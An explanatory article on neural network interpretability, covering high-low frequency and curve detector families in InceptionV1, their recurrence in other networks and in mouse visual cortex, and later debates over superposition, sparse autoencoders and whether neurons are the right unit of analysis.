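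The same arithmetic shows how the expanded weights of a boundary detector cancel. The first detector's high-frequency weights are (+1, −1) and the second's are (−1, +1), so adding them without the ReLU gives (0, 0). In InceptionV1, this cancellation hides the influence of conv2d2 neuron 89 on neuron 345. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues suggested finding the greatest excitation one neuron could cause in another, or calculating the influence separately for particular images.

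Neuron 314, a double boundary detector, has strong positive weights to high-low frequency detectors where its target shape has a boundary and strong negative weights where the object should continue, so a frequency change in the wrong place is evidence against the shape. High-low frequency detectors also contribute to neurons for bumps, divots, lines and curves, to an hourglass detector (365) and to a center-surround texture detector (276).

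To measure where high-low frequency detectors matter most, Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the overall size of their weights to the family. Eight of the top 20 take part in some form of boundary detection, which the team called "by far" the family's main contribution. Boundary detection is the largest single use, but the other 12 neurons do something else.

Olah's team suggested that boundary detectors seem to be the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, preserves an early feature only if later layers benefit from it, so the team asked which later features could account for the early ones. It is clear from the weights that boundary detectors use the family, but showing that this use caused the family to form would require following the neurons through training or training a network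 that cannot use them in this way. Larger high-low frequency detectors also appear in mixed4a, where the original family continues to help with more complex shapes.

### Other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, InceptionV4 (a later and deeper relative of InceptionV1) and ResNetV2-50, which has connections that skip layers. In each of these three networks, the family covers all orientations. Olah and colleagues had earlier shown examples from a fourth, VGG19. The matches are individual neurons rather than combinations of neurons chosen to imitate the originals.

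The detectors also occur at similar depths. Counting by layers, they are about 33% of the way through InceptionV1 and InceptionV4 and 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. The agreement is less precise than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight layers with learned weights, and moving the detectors by one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

The circuit behind high-low frequency detectors also recurs in other networks. When the team factored the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, each network had one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor with nearly opposite spatial patterns. This is stronger evidence than similar visualizations alone, since neurons with different circuits could produce similar visualizations.

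All of these networks were trained on the same collection of photographs. To see whether the training data mattered, Schubert and colleagues examined a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs. They found candidate detectors for three directions of frequency change, which they described as approximate. Blurred backgrounds are common in photographs, and the team conceded that a network trained on artificial images might not develop the detectors at all.

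*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) provides indirect support from probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognize a concept from one layer's activations. Probes for high-low frequency patterns were most accurate in the intermediate layers, while probes for snakes became steadily more accurate with depth. A probe can combine many neurons, so the result suggests where the information is easiest to read but doesn't establish that single neurons detect it.

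### Mouse visual cortex

In 2020, some neuroscientists told Olah's team that high-low frequency detectors, first found in artificial networks, might later be found in animals. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons with a similar division in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex.

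On the first day, researchers showed a mouse 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They then used these models to create the image with the highest predicted response for each neuron, along with 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping a predicted response of at least 85% of that maximum. This method closely resembles feature visualization with a diversity term. On the second day, they showed the new images to the same mouse and recorded from the same neurons.

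The models covered 33,714 neurons in 14 mice. The median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after adjusting for noise in the recordings. In tests on 500 neurons from eight living mice, the varied synthetic images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image.

For many neurons, one part of the image hardly changed across the 20 images, while the other part contained different pieces of the same texture. The researchers call this bipartite invariance, because the neuron tolerates shifts in one part of its field of view but not in the other. To test it, they built images that kept the first part fixed and varied only the texture in the second. These produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images made entirely from pieces of texture produced 31%.

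The two parts usually differed in spatial frequency. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about 76% preferred higher frequencies in the shift-tolerant part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the opposite. Ding and colleagues suspected that such neurons help to separate objects from their backgrounds. They took photographs of birds in which people had outlined the bird, and replaced the bird and background with stripes. Some images had the same stripes throughout, while in others the stripes changed frequency, orientation or both at the bird's outline. For 99.1% of the neurons, the most activating image contained a boundary:

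- 39.2% preferred a change in frequency alone.
- 21.6% preferred a change in orientation alone.
- 38.3% preferred a change in both.

Most simulated simple and complex cells, the classical types, preferred uniform stripes instead. The larger number of images with boundaries therefore does not by itself explain the preference for boundaries.

This last experiment was run entirely in the models. In the University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026), coauthor Alexander Ecker said that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model" and that experiments in mice had confirmed them. The experiments support his claim for the two-part structure, but the researchers did not show the striped birds to mice.

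Ding and colleagues compared their neurons with high-low frequency detectors, writing that the property "closely parallels" the artificial neurons and may be a shared way of detecting boundaries in biological and artificial vision. A preprint of the same work, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), made the stronger suggestion that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system, but the published wording fits the evidence better.

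The mouse neurons most clearly resemble InceptionV1's detectors in preferring different frequencies on the two sides and in probably helping to find boundaries, but they are much more selective about what each side contains. InceptionV1's detectors combine a general signal for fine texture with one for coarse texture, and both signals vary little with orientation. In the mouse, replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%, and replacing the texture with one that suited another neuron reduced it to 74%. To respond fully, a mouse neuron therefore needs a particular coarse pattern in a particular place, next to a particular kind of fine texture.

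It is also unclear whether the mouse brain builds these neurons in the same way. Ding and colleagues studied wiring using a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with a microscopic map of its neurons' connections. They analyzed 19 neurons and the 570 neurons that receive signals from them, and found that the receiving neurons tend to be more tolerant of changes in the image. The analysis did not test whether the two-part neurons combine separate groups of high-frequency and low-frequency inputs, as the detectors in InceptionV1 do.

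## Are the families real? What later work found

Olah's team suspected that much of early vision is as regular as the high-low frequency detectors. They wrote in the catalog that many neurons in vision models seem to fall into families, where a dozen neurons may detect the same feature in different orientations or colors, and that the same families seem to recur across models. Researchers already knew this about the Gabor filters and color-contrast detectors in the first layer, but the team was surprised to see it in later layers too.

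The team left open whether the families are fundamental or just a somewhat arbitrary taxonomy that people find helpful, whether a better taxonomy exists, and why features form families at all. They also asked how widely the families recur, and whether there might be a "periodic table of low-level visual features". The comparison is to Dmitri Mendeleev, who according to a well-known story wrote each chemical element on a card and tried out arrangements. Biologists also classified species long before they had genetics or a theory of evolution. These precedents are a reason to sort neurons without a theory, but they don't guarantee that a theory will follow.

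### Symmetry in the weights

The best early evidence that the families are more than a filing system came from *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. In it, Olah and colleagues looked for symmetry in the weights as well as in the neurons' responses. The formal condition for equivariance, for a function *f* and a transformation *g*, is:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, *f*(*x*) is a list of their activations at one position in the image. On the left of the equation, *g* rotates the image around that position by a tenth of a turn, and on the right, it moves each activation one place along the list. The equation holds only approximately, and some families are missing transformed copies.

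Color-contrast detectors vary in both hue and orientation, and the two interact. If a detector responds to orange on the left and blue on the right, shifting its hues halfway around the color wheel gives the same result as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a detector for blue on the left and orange on the right.

The weights between families have a matching symmetry. If *T* transforms a neuron *a* in one layer and a neuron *b* in the next, for example by rotating both through the same angle, then:

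W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

For rotations, the small grid of weights between the two neurons rotates too. The architecture does not require any of this. A convolutional network must use the same weights at every position, but the weights of a horizontal line detector need not be a rotated copy of those of a vertical line detector.

This difference also suggests why families form. An image network without convolutions learns Gabor filters at many positions, orientations and scales. Convolution supplies the copies at different positions, so a convolutional network only has to learn the rotated, resized and recolored ones. If this is right, families appear where photographs have a symmetry that isn't built into the architecture.

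Olah and colleagues then trained a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, with rotation built in. Half of its neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond the same way at every rotation. They did not tune the network, and its accuracy was "abysmal", but its version of mixed3b contained analogues of InceptionV1's curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur families. The team counted this as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so they are not evidence for the families, but it left the network free to learn patterns that the team had never seen.

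The article's evidence is mostly visual, and its authors chose some of the circuits because their weights were clean. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) described existing demonstrations of learned equivariance as qualitative and set out to measure it.

*Branch Specialization* reported that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in one small branch of the network. The team had grouped these neurons by what they detect, so their sharing a branch would be a strange coincidence if "curve-related" were only a convenient label.

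Voss and colleagues also made a prediction from the weights. Since spatial frequency appeared to be the second largest difference in what first-layer neurons connect to, after color, a first layer with more than two branches might sort its neurons by frequency as well. The researchers trained a small network with four branches, and these specialized in:

- high-frequency black-and-white patterns
- mid-frequency patterns, mostly black and white
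- mid-frequency color
- low-frequency color

This is stronger evidence for broad groupings than for the catalog's finer ones. In AlexNet's later layers, the researchers saw dozens of small clusters instead of one overall split, and found it hard to be confident that they weren't seeing patterns in noise.

### Superposition and the missing curve detectors

Cataloging neurons assumes that the neuron is the right thing to classify. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had more cautiously defined features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as the simplest case. They needed this broader definition because of polysemantic neurons. One example is neuron 55 in mixed4e, a layer well past early vision, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret because, if two connected neurons have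 five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues proposed that these neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. In their example, a neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network appeared to spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than form another pure car detector. This could work because a layer with *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart.

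Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo this mixing. Such a model approximates a layer's activations **x** as:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

Each **d**_i is the direction of one feature, *f*_i is how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a constant. The model has more directions than the layer has neurons. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalizes the sum of the *f*_i, so only a few features are active at a time.

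Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the five layers in the catalog. The autoencoder had four times as many features as neurons in conv2d1 and eight times as many in the two Inception modules, where Gorton analyzed one branch per module. Several neurons split into simpler parts:

| Neuron | What activates it | Features it splits into |
|---|---|---|
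| conv2d1, 44 | a mixture that the catalog left uncategorized | brightness gradients in various orientations, color contrast, complex Gabors |
| mixed3b, 376 | boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | a general boundary detector and one specific to fur |
| mixed3b, 359 | curves in two very different orientations | mainly two single-curve detectors and a double-curve detector |

Gorton suspected that the remaining double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features grew. This fits the suspicion, but it also means the result depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

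The paper's title refers to gaps in the family of ten curve detectors. Gorton measured how features responded to artificial curves with a range of orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to intermediate orientations that no single neuron covered. A catalog of neurons could not have listed these other features, because each is a combination of several neurons.

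Gorton called the paper a "very early report" and did not systematically defend its selected examples, though they seemed representative. The examples show that some of the catalog's 1,056 neurons can be split into simpler features, but not how many.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied a similar method to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of features active, here 32. Bozoukov trained it on whole layers because a feature can spread across branches. In the 5×5 branches, features for animals in particular poses were common in mixed4b, and features for particular species were common in mixed4d and mixed4e. Color features in mixed4d drew heavily on a 1×1 branch. Branches therefore seem to specialize even when researchers study combinations of neurons, though this paper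 also gives examples and not a full taxonomy.

### Ten curve detectors or one continuous feature

If people keep finding new curve detectors between the known ones, the family may not have a definite number of members. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argued that the curve neurons all draw on one continuous feature. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and one of them, Nick Cammarata, also coauthored the catalog.

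A standard sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, which can only be more or less active. Fel and colleagues grouped directions into blocks instead:

x ≈ Σ z_g · D_g

Here **D**_g holds the directions in block *g*, and **z**_g holds the block's coordinates. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but the coordinates within an active block can vary freely. The length of **z**_g gives the feature's strength, and the individual coordinates specify which version is present.

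In InceptionV1, one block was active for curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues had given it 16 dimensions, far more than a circle of orientations needs. They rotated an artificial curve through a full turn, recorded the block's contribution at each angle, and split the resulting loop into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% in total.

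A simplified case shows how one continuous feature could look like a family of neurons. Suppose a layer encodes a curve's orientation θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A neuron that prefers the orientation θ_k can then compute:

cos(θ − θ_k) = cos θ_k · cos θ + sin θ_k · sin θ

The neuron's fixed weights are cos θ_k and sin θ_k. Its response peaks at θ_k and falls to half that peak 60 degrees away. Adding second and third harmonics of equal strength makes the neuron more selective, with its response falling to half at just under 30 degrees.

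Ten neurons with different values of θ_k would look like ten features, although they all sample the same variable. This fits the finding in *Curve Detectors* that each neuron's response fades gradually as the orientation changes. Gorton's extra features would then be finer samples of the same range, and the number of curve detectors would depend on how finely the network, or the researcher's autoencoder, divides the orientations.

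The loop alone is weak evidence for this, because any family of neurons with overlapping responses to different orientations will trace a loop as a curve rotates. The method also put all the orientations in one block, which is more informative. But this method is designed to find blocks, just as a sparse autoencoder can find only single directions, so each method's results tend to support the assumption built into it.

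Fel and colleagues also tested both methods on artificial data made by adding together known features, many of them curved. The block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each feature, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder, but the test favored them because the data followed their assumptions. In DINOv3, a newer vision network, blocks with two to four dimensions described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did. This is better evidence because nobody designed DINOv3 to fit the method, but it concerns a different network from InceptionV1.

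Fel and colleagues also used the second harmonic to explain why some families repeat every 180 degrees. This harmonic is the same after a half turn, so a neuron that uses only this harmonic cannot distinguish opposite orientations. They described these families as curve detectors, whereas the examples in Olah and colleagues' article on equivariance are edge and line detectors. Line detectors don't need this explanation, because a line looks the same after a half turn. The explanation may be more relevant to the early curve detectors, since a strong second harmonic would produce their echo responses to opposite curves.

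Color families may also be continuous. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* cites research in which image models represented colors on smooth surfaces organized by hue, saturation and lightness. A family of center-surround units for different hues could be samples from such a surface.

### The case for neurons

Other recent work defends the neuron as the unit of study. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) calls superposition "the wrong explanation for InceptionV1". Cammarata argues that the network's late layers are confusing because of problems with its architecture, and that weak interpretability tools made these problems look worse. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, compared with 99%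 to 100% in the improved version.

Cammarata also reinterpreted the car circuit from *Zoom In*, which he and Olah found in 2019. If the network had stored the car feature across dog neurons, later neurons should read that combination back out, but he found none that do. He wrote that he knew of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things during training. In one example from a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. If researchers saw the neuron only after training, its inputs could look unrelated.

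Cammarata now disagrees with *Zoom In* about the neuron that responds to cats and cars. *Zoom In* explicitly ruled out a shared feature, because the visualizations contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. One way to settle this would be to show the neuron plain V shapes, and cats and cars without them. The report also quotes critics of the essay's wider claims, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who said it amounts to little more than a hunch. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis.

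Most of this concerns late layers, so it is only indirect evidence about the catalog. However, Olah's team had similarly suspected that a training problem caused the messy first-layer filters. Gorton's examples are also less extreme than the neuron for cats and cars. A boundary detector that prefers fur could be a neuron with one main feature and a related secondary one, and a double-curve detector at least combines two curves. Neuron 44 in conv2d1 is harder to explain this way, although the gradients, color contrasts and edges it responds to are all simple changes across an image.

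The other evidence for neurons comes from language models:

- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of only what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel.
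- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one role or one that is far more important than the others. They also found some that are genuinely polysemantic.
- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.

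None of these three studies tested InceptionV1, so their figures cannot be applied to it. Shone and Dunlap's result also concerns only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so a neuron could still represent different concepts at different times. Their approach resembles the catalog's use of outgoing weights, for example to work out what the triangle detectors are for.

### How far the families recur

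Olah and colleagues' idea of a periodic table of visual features depends on universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could catalog visual features once and recognize them in every network. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models that are especially important to society. *Zoom In* also allows for a middle case in which some lessons carry over between models and researchers must learn others from scratch for each one.

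Olah and colleagues called their own evidence "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in several architectures and in networks trained on scene photographs. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons can detect different things. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, for example, would often respond to the same photographs. The team therefore set a higher standard, under which researchers should characterize several features, show that those same features form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them.

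High-low frequency detectors come closest to meeting this standard, because Schubert and colleagues compared the detectors' circuits as well as their responses in several networks. The first layer's division between color and black-and-white neurons is also robust. *Branch Specialization* found it in AlexNet, in other architectures with a split first layer, and in networks trained on scene photographs. Most families in the catalog have had no comparable test.

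Fel and Cammarata's findings also make it harder to decide when two networks share a feature. Unlike chemical elements, curve orientations vary continuously. If the curve detectors sample one continuous feature, a network with eight of them and a network with sixteen could have the same feature, and a table of features should list it once. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks have coarser neurons, such as one that covers many kinds of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for specific cars. Matching networks neuron by neuron could therefore miss features that they share.
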